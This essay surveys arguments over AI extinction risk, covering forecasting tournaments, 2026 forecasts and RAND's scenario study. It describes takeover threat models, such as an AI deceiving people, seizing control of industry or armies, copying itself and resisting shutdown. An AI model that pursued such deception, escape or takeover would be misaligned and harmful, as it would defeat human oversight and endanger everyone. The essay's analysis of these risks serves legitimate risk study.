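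Titotal was right that a large enough advantage beats skill, but a test against one opponent doesn't show how large the advantage must be against another. Some advantages are enough against anyone. A lone king can't give checkmate, so a player with only a king can never win, and a beginner can know this without considering any lines of play. Humanity's advantage over an AI might be as decisive if people discovered the AI early, while it still depended on them for electricity and computers. Titotal's critics answered that a capable AI would not reveal itself at that stage. Titotal accepted that secrecy, new technology and betrayal, none of which exist in chess, would favor the more intelligent side.

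The analogy works only if the gap in ability is wide, but the stronger side doesn't have to be perfect, because it needs only one route that works. A reader of *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* pointed out that chess programs still misjudge some positions that people can solve, yet these programs beat every human.

### An AI need not be an opponent

Yudkowsky's visitor can predict reaching the airport only because the friend knows the city and wants to take them there. The chess analogy likewise assumes that the AI is trying to defeat people. In *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023), Quintin Pope argues that this assumption is usually false for the part of alignment research that tries to train AI systems to have good values. A security measure that blocks 99 percent of new attacks will soon block almost none, because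 attackers adapt to it. But if a training method produces good values 99 percent of the time, using it doesn't lower its success rate, because no opponent is looking for its weak points during training.

Pope accepts that users deliberately try to make AI systems misbehave, and that an AI with sufficiently bad values would itself be an opponent. He argues that developers can try to avoid creating such an AI, and that they don't face an opponent while they are trying.

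A critic agreed that training isn't hostile, but described it as a search for whatever program scores best. If most combinations of scoring rules and training data lead to an AI with bad values, developers have to choose very carefully before any opponent exists. Yudkowsky's dialogue supports this reading, since its security expert says that strong selection for particular outcomes matters more than malice. Pope had argued earlier in the exchange that AI systems trained on large amounts of text have become much better at inferring what people intend from limited examples. So Pope and the critic disagree mainly about how many ways of training an AI would give it good values.

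Even a 99 percent success rate may not be enough if developers train many systems. If each of 100 systems has an independent 1 percent chance of having bad values, the probability that at least one does is 63 percent. How dangerous that one would be depends on whether it is more capable than the other 99, which could help people stop it.

The 75 percent in the ten-route example is therefore the risk *if* there is a capable opponent. If the chance that such an opponent ever exists is 4 percent, the risk from it is 3 percent. Someone can reach a low estimate by arguing that an AI with both the ability and the motive is unlikely, without listing any routes to extinction. That argument needs its own evidence, but it depends little on how many routes they can think of.

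### Arguments that reach us because they persuade

Manheim's account also applies to arguments. A debater who knows which objections an audience will raise can choose a case that survives them, just as a burglar chooses the unlocked window. Bostock went further in a reply to another commenter, saying that we should treat every source of ideas as adversarial unless there is strong evidence that it isn't. Even if nobody intends to deceive us, persuasive ideas spread further, so the arguments we hear have already been selected for persuasiveness. Bostock made an exception for colleagues at a trading firm who openly discuss their strategies and whom you regularly see profit from them.

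Suppose half of the arguments that reach a reader are flawed, and the reader's usual objections would expose 60 percent of flawed arguments. If an argument survives those objections, the chance that it is flawed falls from 50 to 29 percent. But if the reader hears only arguments that have already survived those objections, all of them will pass, and the chance stays at 50 percent.

Bostock's rule would let people ignore any argument they dislike, because every argument they hear has spread somehow. They could even ignore Bostock's post, which LessWrong's moderators selected for a wider readership. Arguments that AI will probably cause extinction have also spread partly because people find them compelling, so the rule is no reason to distrust only the reassuring arguments.

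Bostock's trading firm suggests a narrower rule, that readers have more reason to discount an argument if it would have spread just as well had it been false. Traders who act on false ideas lose money, so the ideas that survive at the firm are more likely to be true. Similarly, mathematicians discard a proof when someone finds an error in it. By contrast, arguments about human extinction, on either side, are rarely tested in a way that would expose their mistakes.

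## Did forecasters who put AI extinction below one percent make this mistake?

Superforecasters have faced more tests of that kind than almost anyone, but on subjects such as elections, prices and protests, where the outcome is known soon enough to show who was wrong. Bostock thinks that when some of them turned to AI and human extinction, they considered a pandemic, a nuclear war and chemical weapons, decided that none would kill everyone, and stopped there. He correctly recalled their estimate as less than one percent. It is harder to establish how they reached it, but they left a long written record.

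### The tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, climate change, biological threats and related subjects. The summaries that swap those two numbers must be wrong, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about AI.

Ezra Karger, one of the organizers, explains the procedure in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them in separate teams of superforecasters and experts. Next, the organizers merged the teams so that the two groups had to argue with each other. Finally, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts. Participants had to explain their forecasts and could revise them at every stage.

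Because nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, the organizers rewarded people making forecasts beyond 2030 for guessing what other participants would predict, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for good explanations. People who were better at guessing others' forecasts tended to give lower risk estimates. Rose Hadshar, who summarized the AI results with the institute, warns against reading too much into this. The superforecasters did better than the experts only at predicting other superforecasters, who are a fairly small social group and have spent years discussing forecasts together.

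These were the median forecasts for AI:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

"Catastrophe" meant that more than a tenth of humanity dies within five years, and "extinction" included any fall in the population to below 5,000. Neither definition covers a future in which billions of people live under a permanent AI tyranny, so 0.38 percent is not a p(doom) in the usual sense.

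The superforecasters did not dismiss AI, which they thought was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction by 2100. They also agreed with the experts about asteroids, volcanoes and other natural causes, which both groups gave about a 0.004 percent chance of causing extinction. Scott Alexander observes in *The Extinction Tournament*, on Astral Codex Ten, that the groups agreed where there was clear past data and disagreed about things that had never happened.

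The exact figures may depend on how the question was asked. When the organizers surveyed the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 percent in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds instead of percentages and gave different examples. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, an employee said the difference had surprised the organizers. The employee thought superforecasters and experts would be less affected by such changes, but nobody had checked.

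### What the forecasters wrote

Each team summarized its members' arguments, and Hadshar quotes these summaries at length. They contain much of what Bostock says was missing. One team wrote that AI systems "would only need to obtain strong control over the logistics chain" to do major harm. Another imagined an AI that lowers the oxygen in the atmosphere to stop metal from corroding. A third suggested that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, the reverse of Bostock's example of an overheated atmosphere. Teams also mentioned nanobots, engineered diseases, wars between rival AI systems, and an AI that turns all available matter into computers. One team included a catch-all for technologies "not currently contemplated".

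So the participants as a group did think of such routes, though not every superforecaster necessarily did. The teams were mixed from the third stage on, and the stranger routes appear mostly as arguments for higher forecasts, so they may have come from people who were already worried.

A few passages resemble Bostock's description. One team discussed nuclear first strikes, swarms of killer drones and engineered diseases, but replied that AI might make first strikes less likely, that armies are developing weapons against drones, and that AI could also help with vaccines. Another team listed nanomachines and new pathogens, with reasons for doubt in brackets after each. Both teams were discussing the death of a tenth of humanity, not extinction.

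The arguments against extinction were usually more general. Several teams pointed out how hard it would be to find and kill all but 5,000 people. Two million people live in the Sahara, and perhaps ten thousand belong to tribes with no contact with the outside world. An AI would have little reason to hunt them down, since they pose no threat to it.

The argument about remote people holds even for weapons nobody has invented, as long as an attacker has to seek people out. It fails if an AI removes the oxygen from the air, because that would kill an isolated tribe without anyone looking for it. At least two teams wrote down both this argument and a route to extinction through the atmosphere or climate, so if they made a mistake, it was giving too little weight to something they had already thought of.

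According to the participant who replied to Bostock, most superforecasters never got as far as comparing weapons, because they couldn't picture an AI powerful enough to be a threat. In an account that Astral Codex Ten quotes, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, says many suspected that the recent progress was the same kind of hype that had led to disappointment before. One thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causes, until McCluskey pointed him to existing research. McCluskey dealt with only a small fraction of the participants, though, so other teams may have been different.

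If most superforecasters were stuck at this point, they may have overlooked ways for AI to become powerful, rather than ways for a powerful AI to kill everyone. A survey after the tournament suggests that this only partly explains their low numbers. Among the 78 superforecasters who responded, the median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225 percent. When the organizers told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives by 2070, the median rose to 1 percent. The AI experts' median rose from 2 to 6 percent. Assuming AGI reduced the gap between the two groups from a factor of nine to a factor of six, which leaves most of it unexplained.

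The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, or that changes the world about as much. Someone could assume that such AI exists and still be unable to imagine an AI that can defeat every army on Earth.

### How much a missed route would matter

Suppose two forecasters each put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.38 percent, and each reached it by multiplying three numbers.

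| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| AI becomes vastly more capable than people by 2100 | 20% | 80% |
| If so, it acts in a way that threatens everyone's life | 10% | 50% |
| If so, everyone dies | 19% | 0.95% |
| **Chance of extinction** | **0.38%** | **0.38%** |
| Chance of extinction if the third number should be 95% | 1.9% | 38% |

Both overlooked so many routes that their third number should have been 95 percent. Correcting it multiplies A's estimate by five and B's by a hundred. B relied almost entirely on the difficulty of killing everyone, so B's conclusion no longer holds if there is an easy way to do it. A thought the situation would probably never arise, so A could have missed nearly every route and still ended below 2 percent.

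Bostock's charge is therefore very serious for a forecaster like B and much less so for one like A. According to the tournament participant, most superforecasters were more like A. The survey also suggests this, since the median superforecaster gave AGI only a 13 percent chance of arriving by 2070. However, nobody asked the superforecasters for these three numbers.

### Eight weeks of argument

Several participants complained afterwards about the quality of the tournament. One recalled people who gave an event a higher chance of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Others said there were too many questions to discuss any of them properly. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller follow-up study on AI alone to find out what was causing the disagreement.

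The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI risk, according to its summary of *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The eleven skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts. The eleven concerned participants were experts recommended by effective altruists and by staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project. For eight weeks, both groups read, wrote to one another and talked by video. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

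The skeptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10 percent at the start to 0.12 percent at the end. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent. Many of those who changed their estimates said the arguments they had heard were not the reason.

This comes close to a test of Bostock's explanation. If the skeptics' estimates were low because their lists of routes were short, eight weeks with people who had longer lists should have raised those estimates. The curriculum advisers in Oklahoma improved their lists of majors as soon as a computer showed them what they had forgotten. The skeptics heard the other side's case in detail and could summarize it well, but their estimates moved by 0.02 percentage points.

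But a person can hear about a possibility without taking it seriously, as Darwin did with Galton's theory of heredity. A reader of the study also noticed that the skeptics' summary left out the concerned group's first point, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. So the test counts against the idea that the skeptics hadn't heard of enough routes to extinction, but it can't show that they judged those routes correctly.

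The institute identified four main sources of disagreement:

- how long it will take for AI to become far more capable than people in every relevant area
- how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing everyone would remain difficult even for an advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger

Only the difficulty of killing everyone is directly about routes to extinction. The largest measured difference was about timing. When the institute asked when AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned group's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450. Yet the skeptics gave a 90 percent chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95 percent of economically relevant areas by 2100, compared with the concerned group's 88 percent, so these skeptics, at least, could imagine very capable AI.

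The two groups made similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The skeptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being, and the concerned group gave 40 percent. Those outcomes cover much more than extinction, but 30 percent would still be a strange forecast from people who had ruled out every danger they could think of and concluded that none was left.

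The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, which explains their low forecasts better than a short list of extinction routes would. This assumption makes sudden extinction by any route less likely, including routes nobody has listed, so naming another route does not weaken it. It is also an appeal to a reference class, which is a kind of defense Bostock accepts. But the concerned group started from a different reference class, the arrival of more intelligent species, such as the humans who drove large mammals extinct on most continents.

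The skeptics also distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. Suppose an argument for catastrophe has five steps, each depending on the one before. Giving each step an 80 percent chance results in 33 percent overall, while giving each step 50 percent results in 3 percent. A fairly modest difference in how much people trust this kind of reasoning becomes a tenfold difference in the result.

Readers of the study disagreed about what this difference meant. One suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to argue at length, because the other side can simply say that it has never happened before. Another accepted that explanation but replied that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that this one's failure to persuade people with good track records is a strong sign that it is wrong too.

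The skeptics said a demonstration of certain AI capabilities would change their minds, which a longer list of scenarios would not have provided. According to Karger's interview with 80,000 Hours, they gave about a 1 percent chance that an independent evaluator such as METR would conclude by 2030 that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. If that happened, their estimate of the risk would rise from 0.1 to 1 percent.

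Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest that the original tournament ended in stalemate because people on both sides looked for evidence that confirmed what they already thought, which is easier when the outcome won't be known for decades. The strongest believers in AI risk made especially extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and overestimated how worried other people were.

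On this evidence, Bostock probably misdescribed how most of these forecasters reached their number. They relied more on the expectation that change will be slow than on a list of weapons. That expectation needs its own support, and it has a poor record on AI.

### What the superforecasters got wrong about AI

By 2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Four were about AI performance. Three of these used standard tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and QuALITY (comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems did in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the actual outcomes.

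| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. If the four results were independent, they would favor the experts' view of AI progress over the superforecasters' by about 65 to 1. But the same advances in language models contributed to all four. If they are counted as one result, the evidence favors the experts by only between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1.

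Two other questions from the tournament gave similar evidence. The median superforecaster predicted that the most expensive training run by 2024 would cost $35 million, while the median expert predicted $65 million. In 2023 Astral Codex Ten cited a leak that put the cost of training GPT-4 at $63 million. The superforecasters expected that no AI would pass a Turing test, which requires being mistaken for a human in conversation, until about 2060, while the experts expected 2045. Alexander thought GPT-4 was already very close and that an AI was on track to pass by the 2030s.

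Some forecasts were closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast for the best 2025 score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40 percent, and the actual score was 40.7 percent. The forecasts were also fairly close on two tests of software engineering and computer use, but 20 percentage points too low on a test of hacking.

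### What those errors imply about extinction

Faster progress should raise an estimate of extinction risk, but perhaps not by much. Forecaster A gave a 20 percent chance that AI would become vastly more capable than people by 2100. If A now considers this certain, A's estimate of extinction risk rises from 0.38 to 1.9 percent. Forecaster B gave an 80 percent chance, so the same change raises B's estimate only from 0.38 to 0.48 percent. Both should probably also raise their second number, the chance of extinction if such AI is built, since people will have less time to learn how to control it. The institute called back a few tournament participants in May 2023, after the release of GPT-4, and according to Astral Codex Ten they mostly kept their old forecasts.

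The errors are stronger evidence against the assumption that the world changes slowly. Someone who used it to predict both test scores and extinction has seen it fail on the scores, and should trust it less on extinction. But the same tournament also contains evidence for the assumption, because heavy industry changed more slowly than the superforecasters predicted. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They expected machines to remove 320,000 tons of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the machines removed 10,000. Some of the skeptics in the 2023 study had argued that an AI would need strong physical as well as cognitive capabilities to do severe harm. If so, the errors about hydrogen and carbon capture are also relevant to predicting extinction.

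Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and individuals in both groups did no better than a simple rule that predicted no change. The Forecasting Research Institute also found no significant correlation between a person's accuracy on these questions and their estimates of long-term risk. Only four of the questions were about AI performance, which is too few to say with much confidence whether the people who were right about AI were also more worried.

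The errors also don't show that the forecasters' lists of routes to extinction were incomplete. A person can underestimate how soon AI will win a mathematics medal and still be right that nothing could kill the last 5,000 people. Predicting every test score correctly wouldn't show that a list was complete either, since the forecaster might still have missed the route involving oxygen.

### Estimates in 2026

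More recent forecasts are mostly about catastrophe, again defined as the death of at least a tenth of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its regular panel of AI experts in May and June 2026. Its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched in September, that collects forecasts from language models.

| Catastrophe caused by AI | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
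|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| AI experts, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Language models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |

The superforecasters' old figures are lower than everyone else's at every date in the table. The table doesn't show that experts have become less worried since 2022, because its rows come from different people answering slightly different questions.

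None of the 2026 figures is an estimate of extinction risk. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was about a fifth of their median for catastrophe, and the AI experts' was about a quarter. If similar ratios held today, the expert panel's 5 percent would correspond to about 1 percent for extinction, and the models' 12.3 percent to between 2 and 3 percent. These conversions are rough, because medians from different questions don't have to combine this way.

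Some people with long experience of AI give much higher numbers. The institute contrasts its panel with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who in 2025 put the risk at 25 percent. It describes this as the chance of human extinction within the next few decades, but the news report it links to presents the figure as a p(doom), which may include other disasters. Before reading the tournament results, Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent. He thought many of the skeptics' arguments were poor, but lowered his estimate to 20–25 percent out of respect for their record.

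### Could the models have the same blind spots?

The dashboard reports the median forecast of four models: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 Pro, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. There is some reason to take their forecasts seriously, because in July 2026 a model matched the superforecasters on ForecastBench, the institute's test of forecasting accuracy.

That record has the same limits as a human superforecaster's. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a contest in which people and AI systems compete each season on about fifty questions, such as who will win an election in Nepal. Skill at these doesn't show that a forecaster can judge something that has never happened, like human extinction, for which data are as sparse as they could be. In a report quoted in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, many forecasters said that AI does well on questions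 with plenty of data, such as weather, sports and finance, but struggles where data are sparse.

The models also learned from human writing, which probably included more lists of AI dangers than any human forecaster has read, so they are less likely to omit a route that someone has published. They may also repeat published probabilities, in which case their agreement with human experts comes partly from copying. They would have to infer any route that nobody has written about, because they could not recall it directly from training.

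Taking the median of several models' estimates helps only if the models make different mistakes. Two of the four models come from OpenAI and two from Anthropic, and all of them learned from much the same human writing. Their estimates for 2050 range from 1.5 percent for Opus 5 to 7.5 percent for GPT-6 Astra. But models can disagree about how likely the familiar routes to extinction are and still all miss the same unfamiliar one.

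## Can checking extinction scenarios one by one show that the risk is low?

Several of the superforecasters' teams argued that it would be very hard to kill the last few thousand people on Earth. In 2025 a team at RAND, an American research organization known for its work on nuclear strategy during the Cold War, examined that argument without making any forecasts. A scientist, an engineer and a mathematician took three well-known threats and tried to work out whether an AI could use each of them to kill everybody. They published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, summarized it for general readers in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*

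The team started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity", because they thought people were too adaptable, numerous and widely spread. They counted only the death of every human as extinction, so a war that destroyed civilization but left a few thousand survivors would not qualify. They asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, and set aside whether it would try. The three threats they examined were nuclear war, pathogens and changes to the climate.

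### What RAND found

The nuclear scenario fitted the hypothesis best. Vermeer writes that even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000-plus warheads, some people would most likely survive the explosions, fallout and nuclear winter. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, a news article about the report, quotes the team's conclusion that there was "no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction".

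The team was less sure about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99 percent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand might be enough for the species to recover. But the team thought a deliberate attack could probably kill an even larger share. The main obstacle would be communities that isolated themselves, because the AI would have to reach them in some other way. The team couldn't determine whether a pathogen attack was a likely extinction risk, but couldn't rule it out.

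Ordinary global warming would not cause extinction, since people could move toward the poles. The team then considered what would make the whole planet uninhabitable, and concluded that greenhouse gases much more powerful than carbon dioxide could. They called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but added that AI's role was unclear.

Bostock accused the superforecasters of missing a similar route, in which an AI heats the atmosphere as a by-product of industry. RAND found its version by starting with a familiar threat, climate change, and continuing after the best-known form of it failed as an extinction scenario. So a short list of familiar threats can lead to an unfamiliar route if people examine each one thoroughly. A forecaster who dismissed climate change because people would survive at the poles would have missed this route despite having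 the same list as RAND.

The team also concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

- the objective of causing it
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people, so that they help it and don't notice what it is doing
- the ability to keep operating without humans to maintain it

According to Vermeer, an AI that lacked any of these would fail, but somebody could plausibly build one that had them all, perhaps unintentionally.

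A list of requirements can be more useful than a list of scenarios. If every route to extinction requires an AI to survive without human maintainers, then an AI that can't do so can't cause extinction, even by a route nobody has thought of. But RAND worked out its requirements from three scenarios, and some of those requirements may not apply to other scenarios.

The requirement that the AI intend extinction is the most doubtful. For the heating scenario, RAND argues that nobody could release enough gas by accident, because they would have to hide the work from people who would otherwise stop it. That assumes people could still stop it. An AI that already controlled the world's industry could heat the planet openly, for reasons that had nothing to do with humans, much as people have wiped out other species by clearing land for farms. In a passage The Sociable quotes, the report limits its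 claim about intention to "the three scenarios examined in this study". Vermeer's article says more broadly that an AI's extinction project would fail unless it met all four requirements.

### What three failures would have proved

RAND's hypothesis covers every possible scenario, so one workable scenario would refute it, but it remains unproved however many scenarios fail. In the same way, trying three keys that don't open a door doesn't show that no key will.

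The study is better than the argument Bostock criticizes because the team doubted that AI could cause extinction and looked for a scenario that would prove them wrong, whereas a free-associator stops looking after ruling out the familiar threats. But even if the team had ruled out all three scenarios, the total risk could still have been high, because the study didn't measure how much of that risk the three scenarios account for.

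The word "conclusively" also makes the hypothesis hard to refute. A scenario with a 30 percent chance of killing everyone would not be conclusive, so it might not refute the hypothesis, although no government would consider that risk small. Conversely, a scenario can be physically possible but very unlikely. Suppose the heating scenario would certainly work for an AI that met all four of RAND's requirements. If the chance of meeting each requirement, given the ones before it, is 50 percent, an AI will meet all four about 6 percent of the time. If each chance is 10 percent, the figure is 0.01 percent, and the study is compatible with both results. The requirements also tend to go together, since an AI that is good at persuading people would find it easier to get control of a factory.

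Checking scenarios separately can miss combinations. The RAND team acknowledged this, noting that a less lethal pathogen could still lead to extinction if nuclear weapons then struck the surviving population centers. If a pandemic left 800,000 people alive, an attack that killed 99 percent of them would leave 8,000, and a second such attack would leave 80. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because people who survive a pandemic because they are remote or well protected would also be harder to reach by other means. But the team also pointed out that a small population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster, so a scenario that leaves survivors could still end in extinction later.

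### Taking control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch organization that informs the public about existential risk, published a reply criticizing RAND's team for giving no reason why an advanced AI would limit itself to three fields. It argued that the team had tried to predict the plans of something much more intelligent than themselves, which is a poor method for the same reasons that a list is weak against any able opponent.

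The Observatory's other objection, which doesn't depend on unknown technology, is that an AI could take control before causing extinction. People who seize power rarely do it by killing everyone in the territory they want. In May 1940, the Netherlands surrendered after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about one in 8,000 of the country's nine million inhabitants. An AI might similarly need to defeat only enough people to make further resistance seem pointless, and it might reduce resistance by spreading false stories or paying people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and over any length of time.

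If that happened, the obstacles RAND identified would matter much less. Isolated communities protect humanity from a pandemic only if nobody can spend as long as they need searching for them afterwards, and international monitoring can prevent a secret release of gases only while people run it. RAND asked whether an AI could kill everyone while people were still free to resist, so its answer doesn't cover what could happen after they had lost that freedom.

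The Dutch example makes losing control look easier than it may be. The figure of 1,150 leaves out the soldiers who died in the preceding days of fighting, and the Dutch surrendered to an army that was already in their country and was threatening to bomb other cities. Britain did not surrender, even though German bombing killed tens of thousands of its civilians in 1940 and 1941. An AI would first need something comparable to an army, or a way of making people dependent on it. The Observatory has therefore replaced the question of how an AI could kill everyone with that of how it could take control. The second question probably has more answers, but they need checking too.

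### "Then name one"

A reader of the Observatory's reply thought the Observatory should have described a strategy missing from RAND's list before calling the list incomplete. The reader accepted that people can't reason as a superhuman AI would, but argued that even such an AI has a limited set of tools. The reader also objected that bringing in loss of control changed the question, since RAND had deliberately considered only techniques for causing extinction.

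This demand is fair to someone who says that extinction is likely, but less fair to someone who says only that three scenarios don't cover every possibility, because RAND never claimed that they did. The team had also already partly met the demand by finding the heating scenario. Failing to name a further route is some evidence that there isn't one, but the evidence is weaker if the critic wouldn't recognize a workable route, just as a person in the 11th century would not have recognized the air conditioner.

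Some people who worry about catastrophic risks say they have detailed scenarios but won't publish them because they could help an attacker. The philosopher David Thorstad, a critic of effective altruists' claims about existential risk, has heard this answer when asking how a pandemic could kill everyone. He says he asked a senior effective altruist why they didn't tell the CIA, and got no response. Secrecy can be sensible when a scenario involves weapons, but an argument that outsiders can't examine shouldn't persuade them very much.

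The public answers are still quite general. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that experts mostly worry that people will turn powerful AI into a weapon or lose control of it. Its examples include biological and chemical weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and an AI that copies itself and resists being shut down. These are not detailed enough for the calculations RAND made. More detail would make a scenario easier to check, but also less probable. A critic can therefore dismiss a detailed scenario as far-fetched and a general one as vague.

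### Does the risk retreat when someone checks it?

Thorstad thinks the vagueness is a symptom of a worse problem, which he calls "regression to the inscrutable". He means that effective altruists put more and more confidence in the risks that are hardest to study. In *Evidence, uncertainty, and existential risk* (2025), an episode of Pierson and Gibert's bioethics podcast, he says that scientists can study asteroids, supervolcanoes, climate change and nuclear war, and that each looks unlikely to cause human extinction. He thinks the same is probably true of pandemics, and can name only one mammal species that disease has wiped out, a rat that lived on a single island. People who still believe the total risk is high have to attribute most of it to future technologies, about which there is little evidence. Thorstad thinks that when the more plausible scenarios turn out to be unlikely, people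 should lower their estimates for the less plausible ones too.

The usual reply is that each specific scenario can be improbable even when extinction overall is not. Thorstad accepts this principle. For each fairly specific cause of death, he believes it won't kill him, but he knows that something will.

Suppose there are fifty routes to extinction, at most one of which can happen, and each has a probability of 0.2 percent. The total risk is 10 percent, even though a skeptic could truthfully call each route unlikely. If a study rules out three of them, the total falls only to about 9.5 percent, so under these assumptions we learn very little about the total from checking a few scenarios.

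Suppose that further studies rule out 49 of the fifty routes. The last route's share of the total risk rises from 2 to 100 percent, but its own probability rises only from 0.2 to 0.22 percent, and the total risk falls from 10 to 0.22 percent. Thorstad made essentially this point when Pierson and Gibert asked about a book with fifty sentences. Confirming 49 of them is good evidence that the whole book is true, unless you already know that one sentence is false, in which case it must be the last one. People know that everyone dies of something, but they don't know that humanity will die out this century.

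Hard-to-study risks can therefore reasonably take up a growing *share* of someone's worry, as Pierson suggested and Thorstad agreed. The mistake Thorstad describes is to keep the total at 10 percent after ruling out most of the risks that made it up, by moving their probability to whatever nobody has examined.

His further claim, that the unexamined risks should themselves look less likely, also assumes that the cases have enough in common for one to be evidence about the next. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that a tenth of alarms about extinction are justified and that a hundredth are. They should give the next alarm a 5.5 percent chance of being justified. After five independent false alarms, that chance falls only to 4.4 percent, because five false alarms in a row are quite likely (59 percent) even if a tenth of alarms are justified. If the person had instead thought it equally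 likely that half of alarms are justified and that a hundredth are, the same five false alarms would lower the chance from 25.5 to 2.6 percent. Thorstad's argument is therefore strong against people who thought most of the earlier dangers were real, but much weaker against people who thought each was unlikely.

The same reasoning can raise an estimate. In the example that began at 5.5 percent, one justified alarm after the five false ones would raise the estimate for the next alarm to 8.8 percent. If the failure of the nuclear scenario is a reason to doubt unexamined routes to extinction, RAND's heating scenario is a reason to take them more seriously. The strength of that reason depends on whether an AI could carry out the heating scenario, which RAND left unclear.

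There is also an innocent explanation for why the risks that are hardest to study end up at the top of people's lists. Ben Garfinkel (bgarfinkel on the Effective Altruism Forum) supposes that someone hearing about a new danger gives it about a 10 percent chance of leading to an existential catastrophe. In about nine cases out of ten, understanding the danger much better would make them less worried. If scientists can study only five of ten such dangers well, the estimates for four or five of those will fall close to zero, while the other five stay at 10 percent because nobody has learned enough to change them. The top of the list then consists mostly of dangers that are hard to study, even though nobody has moved any probability from one danger to another.

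Garfinkel expects that a clearer understanding of the risk from AI would probably be reassuring, but he thinks it can still make sense to worry most about AI, because a clearer understanding might also be alarming. But he has noticed that discussions that used to be about AI quickly wiping out humanity are increasingly about something vaguer, "humanity losing control of its future". He doubts that any generation has ever had such control. Nobody chose for farming to replace hunting and gathering, for instance. The Existential Risk Observatory's version of losing control is more definite, because people can check whether an AI has beaten every army or made resistance useless.

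### Who has to prove what?

These disputes often become arguments about the burden of proof. Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10: The nontrivial probability gambit)*, argues that strong claims about the future should start with a very low probability and rise only when somebody offers good evidence. He objects to people who skip that step by saying that a claim surely deserves at least a 1 percent chance. To show that anyone can play this "naming game", he invents a future in which a dictator called Carol tortures everyone for a very long time, and another in which everyone has to listen to endless Christmas carols, to which he would give a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. There are countless such stories, and they can't all be likely.

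One of Thorstad's targets is the philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, who had argued that even a 1 percent chance of extremely high stakes is enough to matter. They were discussing the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will fall steeply and stay low if humanity survives the next few centuries. In a comment on Thorstad's post, Yetter-Chappell replied that his figures were only illustrations. He was objecting that Thorstad had called the case for the hypothesis "inconclusive" as if that were enough to dismiss it. He also thought the futures with carols were far less credible than the hypothesis they were meant to discredit.

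Both points apply to extinction from AI. A 1 percent chance of killing eight billion people means 80 million expected deaths, so anyone who wants to ignore the risk has to show that it is far below 1 percent. Showing that the case for danger is inconclusive doesn't do this. At one in a million, the expected toll is 8,000. But anyone who says the chance is 1 percent rather than one in a million also needs a reason, and "you can't rule it out" doesn't provide one, because it is true of both figures.

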